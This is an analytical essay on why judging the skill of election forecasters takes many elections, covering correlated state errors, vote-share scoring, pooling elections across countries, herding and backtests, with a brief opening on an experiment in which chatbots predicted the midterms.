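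*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), a small experiment published two weeks before the vote, shows how much AI forecasts can depend on polls. Wheeler told ten chatbots to consult polls, betting markets and his own model, and all ten correctly predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. When he took the polls away, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. The ten correct answers provide little more evidence than one would, because the chatbots were reading the same few websites.

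## How many elections a fair test needs

Live tests build up evidence slowly. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates that learning from presidential elections whether a forecaster has any skill would take from 24 years to more than 4,000.

### Beating a coin-flipper

They imagined a forecaster who has the same chance of naming the winner in every presidential election, and a pundit who guesses by tossing a coin. In one example they set the forecaster's chance at 75%, because FiveThirtyEight had been right in three of the previous four elections. After one election, the probability that this forecaster is ahead of the pundit is 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%, and the probability that the forecaster is behind is 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%. Otherwise they are level. The probability of being ahead first reaches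 95% after 24 elections.

| Forecaster's true accuracy | Elections until 95% likely to be ahead | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The calculation assumes that the forecaster's skill never changes, that the pundit knows nothing the forecaster knows, and that elections are independent of each other. Grimmer and colleagues chose these assumptions to make each election as informative as possible. Their paper is dated August 2024, and they do not seem to have published it in a journal.

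Even 96 years is optimistic, because a lead of just one election is treated as enough. If two pundits both tossed coins for 24 elections, the first would be ahead of the second 44% of the time. The skilled forecaster would be ahead only about twice as often. The size of the lead is better evidence of skill, and the skilled forecaster's lead would average six elections.

A second calculation compares two forecasters who give different probabilities. Suppose the favourite truly has an 89% chance in every election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster always says 89% and a rival always says 85%. The first forecaster has the better Brier score whenever favourites have won more than 87% of elections, the midpoint between the two forecasts. It takes 647 presidential elections, or 2,588 years, before the first forecaster is 95% likely to be ahead. Against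 a rival who always says 50%, it takes 28 years.

Grimmer and colleagues report the same waits for absolute error, but this appears to be a mistake. Under their formula, the more confident forecast has the lower absolute error whenever favourites have won more than half the elections, and there is a 97% chance of that after only three elections. A forecaster who always said 100% would then beat one who correctly said 89%, so absolute error is a poor way to score probabilities.

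### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

A presidential election has a separate result in each state, so four elections seem to provide about 200 tests. But if the polls underestimate one party everywhere, a forecaster will make the same kind of mistake in many states at once. Grimmer and colleagues show the effect with a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy:

variance = σ²(1 − r)/(N × T) + σ²r/T

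Here N is the number of states, T is the number of elections, and σ² is the variance of a single call, which equals p(1 − p) for a forecaster who is right with probability p. The correlation between mistakes in any two states in the same election is r. The first term comes from luck particular to each state and shrinks as states are added. The second term comes from luck that all the states share, and only more elections can reduce it.

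For a forecaster who is right 90% of the time, σ² = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If r = 0.5, then with 50 states and four elections, the first term is 0.09 × 0.5/200 = 0.0002 and the second is 0.09 × 0.5/4 = 0.0113. The standard error is the square root of their sum, or about 11 percentage points. If the 200 calls were independent, it would be about 2 points. The 200 calls are therefore only as informative as about 8 independent calls (0.09 divided by the total variance).

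| Correlation between mistakes | Standard error (points) | Equivalent independent calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 8 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 4 |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Wrong calls are probably less correlated than errors in the polls, because a 3-point polling error can change the predicted winner in Wisconsin but not in Wyoming. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 200 calls are worth only 34 independent ones. Using about 3,100 counties instead of 50 states would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number would rise only from 7.8 to 8.0. Mistakes in neighbouring counties are also likely to be more strongly correlated than mistakes in different states.

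The formula also treats every state as equally hard to predict, although a correct prediction in a safe state is little evidence of skill. A forecaster who misses a few large swing states can even do better than a rival on average across states but worse at predicting who wins the presidency.

To allow for these differences, Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections with FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating its probabilities as exactly true. They generated 40,000 histories, each made up of 1,000 repeats of the 2020 election. They asked how long it would take to reliably distinguish the true model from four other forecasts.

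| Rival forecast | State probabilities, Brier score (years) | State winners (years) | Electoral votes, squared error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 68 | 220 | 2,116 |
| The Economist | 84 | 1,268 | 1,208 |
| PredictIt (a betting market) | 88 | 92 | 132 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast, reused | 56 | 108 | 116 |

State results do help if forecasters are scored on probabilities. For The Economist's forecast, they shorten the wait from 1,208 years to 84. Even so, it would take 56 years to distinguish the true model from a forecast made for a different election with a different Democratic candidate. Testing on real elections would take longer, because conditions change and a forecaster who is better in one period may be worse in the next.

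The ranking of two forecasting methods can reverse within a few elections. Poll-based forecasts came closer to the popular vote than the average fundamentals forecast did in 2008 and 2012, but the fundamentals average came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, both had an average error of about 1 point. The comparison somewhat favours the fundamentals, because their figure is an average of 10 to 16 models.

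### Scoring vote shares instead of winners

Andrew Gelman, who helped to build The Economist's model, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He agreed that there are too few elections to rank reasonable forecasts. But he thought the comparison with coin-flipping wasted information, because it used only who won. In 1984, for example, fundamentals models could predict that Ronald Reagan would win about 60% of the two-party vote, so that election was clearly not a coin toss.

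Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who was right 85% of the time, starting in 1980, would need until 2028 to do clearly better than a coin-flipper. A pundit who could recognise the obvious elections would be even harder to beat. This doesn't answer Gelman's objection, because the calculation still scores forecasters on whether they picked the winner.

Two hypothetical forecasters show roughly how much a test gains from using vote shares. One works in a period of wide margins like 1948 to 2004, and the other in a period of narrow margins like 2008 to 2024. For both, we assume that misses follow a bell curve, are independent from year to year, and do not depend on the size of the predicted lead.

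| | Wide margins | Narrow margins |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss, guessing a tie (points) | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Average miss, forecaster (points) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Winners the forecaster would call correctly | 81% | 73% |
| Years to beat a coin-flipper on winners | about 60 | about 110 |
| Years to beat a guess of a tie on vote share | 28 | 64 |

(As before, each wait ends when the forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead.)

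Scoring forecasts on vote share roughly halves the wait for a fair test, but the wait is still long when elections are close. Gelman accepts that if every future election is as close as 2016 and 2020, national forecasts will not be much better than coin tosses. A good score on vote share also doesn't show that a model can predict the Electoral College winner from vote shares, which requires the right assumptions about the states.

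G. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, proposed comparing forecasters with a baseline of "same party as last time" instead of coin flips. Coin flips ignore well-known patterns, such as Wyoming voting Republican. A pundit who flipped a coin for each state and Washington, DC, would get about 25 of 51 contests right, so any competent forecaster would beat that pundit in a single election. Morris's baseline makes the test fairer, but the test then needs more elections.

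### Comparing rivals on the same races

Researchers can also reduce the number of elections they need by scoring rival forecasters on the same ones, because much of the luck then cancels out. Suppose forecaster A's misses have a typical size of 3 points. Forecaster B's figure always differs from A's by 1 point, in a direction unrelated to the result, so B's misses have a typical size of 3.2 points. If both forecast the same elections, about 97 would be enough to make A 95% likely to have the lower average squared error, but if they forecast different elections, each would need about 970.

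The difference between their squared errors explains the saving. If A misses by e and B's forecast is d points away from A's, the difference is

(e + d)² − e² = 2de + d²

The large e² term, which reflects how surprising the election was, has disappeared, and the remainder depends on how far apart the forecasts are. If they differ by 3 points instead of 1, 11 elections are enough. If they are identical, no number of elections can tell them apart. So the tests that need the most elections tend to compare nearly identical forecasts, where choosing the wrong one does little harm.

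This reply assumes that the rivals forecast every race on the same date. It also can't shorten the simulation's waits of 56 to 88 years, because Grimmer and colleagues already compared the rivals on the same simulated elections.

A single result can still count heavily against an extreme forecast. In *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* (Nature, October 2024), Gelman recalls that FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 30% chance in 2016 and the New York Times gave him 15%. Trump's win was twice as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which is weak evidence in its favor. But his win was 30 times as likely under that forecast as under one that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance. Gelman thinks past results can rule out such overconfident forecasts, but that telling reasonable forecasts apart could take hundreds of years.

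Gelman describes another test, proposed by the economist Rajiv Sethi. Each model is assigned an imaginary trader with a budget, who buys and sells election contracts whenever the model's forecast differs from the market price. The trader's profit measures the model's accuracy. Sethi applied this test to The Economist's and FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, and suspects that a coin-flipping trader would lose very large sums. The method uses disagreements throughout the campaign, but hundreds of trades may depend on one election result, so they are no more independent than the states are. If the trader sells before election day, a profit shows that the model predicted later prices, which is a different skill from predicting votes.

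### Pooling elections from many countries

Forecasters can get results much faster if they predict elections in many countries. The worldwide experiment by Kennedy and colleagues produced 36 live results, more than the 24 needed to distinguish a forecaster who is right 75% of the time from one who flips a coin.

With a large collection of elections, researchers can also answer questions that they couldn't answer from a single country. Jennings and Wlezien's *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space* covers 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. In the final week of a campaign, the polling average missed a party's or candidate's share by 2.1 points on average. The error was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s and 2.0 points after 2000. National polls in these records had not become less accurate, although many people thought polling was in crisis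 after the British election of 2015 and the American one of 2016.

Pooling assumes that elections are similar enough for success in one to be evidence about another. In the same data, that similarity depends on the type of election and the date of the forecast. About 200 days before the vote, polls missed by 5.9 points in presidential elections and 3.3 points in legislative ones. By the day before the vote, the errors were nearly equal. A forecaster who worked mainly on early forecasts of legislative elections would therefore look better than an equally skilled one who worked on presidential elections, unless each was compared with a suitable baseline. *Election forecasting* (2020), which uses polls from 338 elections in 44 countries, finds that the best compromise between accuracy and early warning usually comes two to three months before the vote.

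Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill at predicting other things, such as sports or congressional races, is much guide to skill at predicting American presidential elections, which they argue pose distinct problems. They don't discuss other countries, but the same concern applies. Elections in France or Chile can test a way of averaging polls, but not an assumption about how often Michigan and Wisconsin vote together.

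Pooling also helps less when both forecasters are good. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 86%, and their mistakes are independent, the better one needs about 380 elections to be 95% likely to lead. That is more elections than Jennings and Wlezien found in 45 countries over 75 years. Results in different countries may not be independent, since a global recession could hurt many governments at once.

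### Forecasters who copy each other

Gelman points out that a pundit can be as accurate as a forecast by repeating it. Market prices may be accurate for a similar reason. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found that market prices add nothing to election predictions once polls are available, and that modern prices largely follow the polls. Agreement among several models and markets is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because they may all rely on the same information.

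Forecasters also have a reason to avoid standing out. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that 60% is the ideal probability to publish. If the favourite wins, the forecaster can claim a success, and if the favourite loses, the forecaster can say the race was nearly a coin toss. Gelman agreed that this was the "sweet spot". When forecasters all publish similar, cautious probabilities, it is harder to tell which of them is more accurate, as the formula for the difference in squared errors shows.

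Forecasters who use the same polls share those polls' errors. In 16 countries where Jennings and Wlezien knew the sample sizes, random sampling alone should have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual average was 1.8. Much of the error must come from other sources, such as supporters of one party being less willing to answer. Morris, replying to Grimmer and colleagues, wrote that pollsters set the baseline accuracy of forecasts like FiveThirtyEight's. One good or bad year for a poll-based model may therefore mostly reflect the quality of that year's polls.

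### Voters and rules that change

A test of 24 presidential elections that began in 2028 would end in 2120. The 24 elections through 2024 go back to Franklin Roosevelt's first victory in 1932. Parties, voters and polling methods have changed greatly since then, and no forecaster would use the same model for that long. A record of that length would therefore measure how well a team revises its models more than whether any one model works.

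Forecasters disagree about which past elections are relevant. According to *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), FiveThirtyEight's 2024 model allowed for swings as large as the one against Michael Dukakis in 1988, while The Economist's and Silver's models assumed that opinion would stay within the narrow range of recent campaigns. Older elections give a modeller more data, but voters may have changed their minds more easily then. A few elections without large swings can't settle the question, because such swings could be rare but still possible.

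### Forecasts that affect the vote

Publishing a forecast may also change the result it predicts. In *Don't trust the election forecasts*, Grimmer describes two experiments by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes. In the first, more than a third of people gave the same figure for a candidate's chance of winning and share of the vote. In the second, people chose whether to vote in an invented election. Seeing a high probability that their side would win made them less likely to vote, but seeing the same information as a vote share made little difference.

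*The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* (Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,934 people saw different versions of The Economist's forecast, or none, before the 2022 French presidential election. Those who saw only vote shares lowered their estimate of Emmanuel Macron's share by nearly 5 points, which brought it closer to the actual result. Those who saw only his probability of reaching the second round raised their estimate of his share by a similar amount. The experiment measured expectations, not turnout, and the researchers describe the evidence on how polls affect behaviour as mixed.

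Even a small effect could matter in a close race. If 1% of one side's supporters stayed home in an evenly divided election, its vote share would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point. By Gelman's rule of thumb, 0.4 points of the national vote corresponds to about 10 percentage points in the chance of winning, so that side's chance would fall by about 6 percentage points. A forecaster who gave Clinton a 98% chance in 2016 later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the public was "at best a disservice".

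Publishing only a hash of the forecast until after the vote would avoid this problem, but the public could not use the forecast during the campaign.

### What backtests are still good for

Weather forecasters can check a new model against the next day's weather, but a presidential forecaster who changes an assumption may wait four years for a result, and that result will be weak evidence of whether the change helped. Some checks therefore have to use past elections, while others don't need election results.

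Backtests are good at finding errors. *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) describes how The Economist's team ran its 2020 model on the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. Early versions produced results that made no sense. The team also generated fake polls from known settings and checked that the model could roughly recover those settings. This kind of check can expose a programming error without data from a real election.

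These checks did not catch everything. The model needed correlations between the states, and 50 states have 1,225 pairs, far too many to estimate from a few elections, so the team relied on strong assumptions, some of which were wrong. The team noticed some of the problems only after the forecast was public, when a few predicted ranges looked implausible, and had to correct the model and explain the changes. Outside readers found other mistakes because the team had published its code. Broderick and colleagues add that methods such as cross-validation assume that future elections will resemble past ones, which past elections cannot confirm.

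Forecasters can also check how a stated probability moves during a campaign. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) explains that a sound probability should already include any expected change, so on average it should neither rise nor fall. A candidate's chance can drop from 90% to 10%, but this should happen at most one time in nine. If it happened more often, the average of all later forecasts would be below 90%. A model that regularly produces such swings on old or simulated campaigns is overconfident, regardless of who wins.

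A poor backtest can also be a good reason to discard a method, because backtests usually make methods look better than they are. In *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025) tested the popular idea that population trends reveal which party will win in future. For each presidential election from 1952, they fitted a model of how people voted by age, gender, race, income, education and type of area. They then applied it to later elections up to 2020, using the actual characteristics of the people who voted. A real forecaster would have had to predict both the population and its turnout.

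Even with this help, the forecasts for the next election were no better than assuming that the last result would repeat, and their typical error was 22% larger than the error from guessing a tie. A more flexible model with more variables fitted individual votes better but did not improve the forecasts. The population changed slowly, groups changed their loyalties, and the parties changed their policies. Calvo and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period they studied, but anyone who now proposes a purely demographic forecast needs to explain why it should work better in future.

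A successful backtest is less informative, because hindsight may have produced the success. It can still support a comparison between methods if hindsight helped the one that lost. Graefe and colleagues used their leave-one-out test to compare published election models with more cautious alternatives. Averaging the forecasts of eight American models reduced error by 36% compared with the original models, and averaging two Australian models reduced it by 14%. Hindsight had helped the original models, so Graefe and colleagues argue that the improvement in real forecasts should be at least as large.
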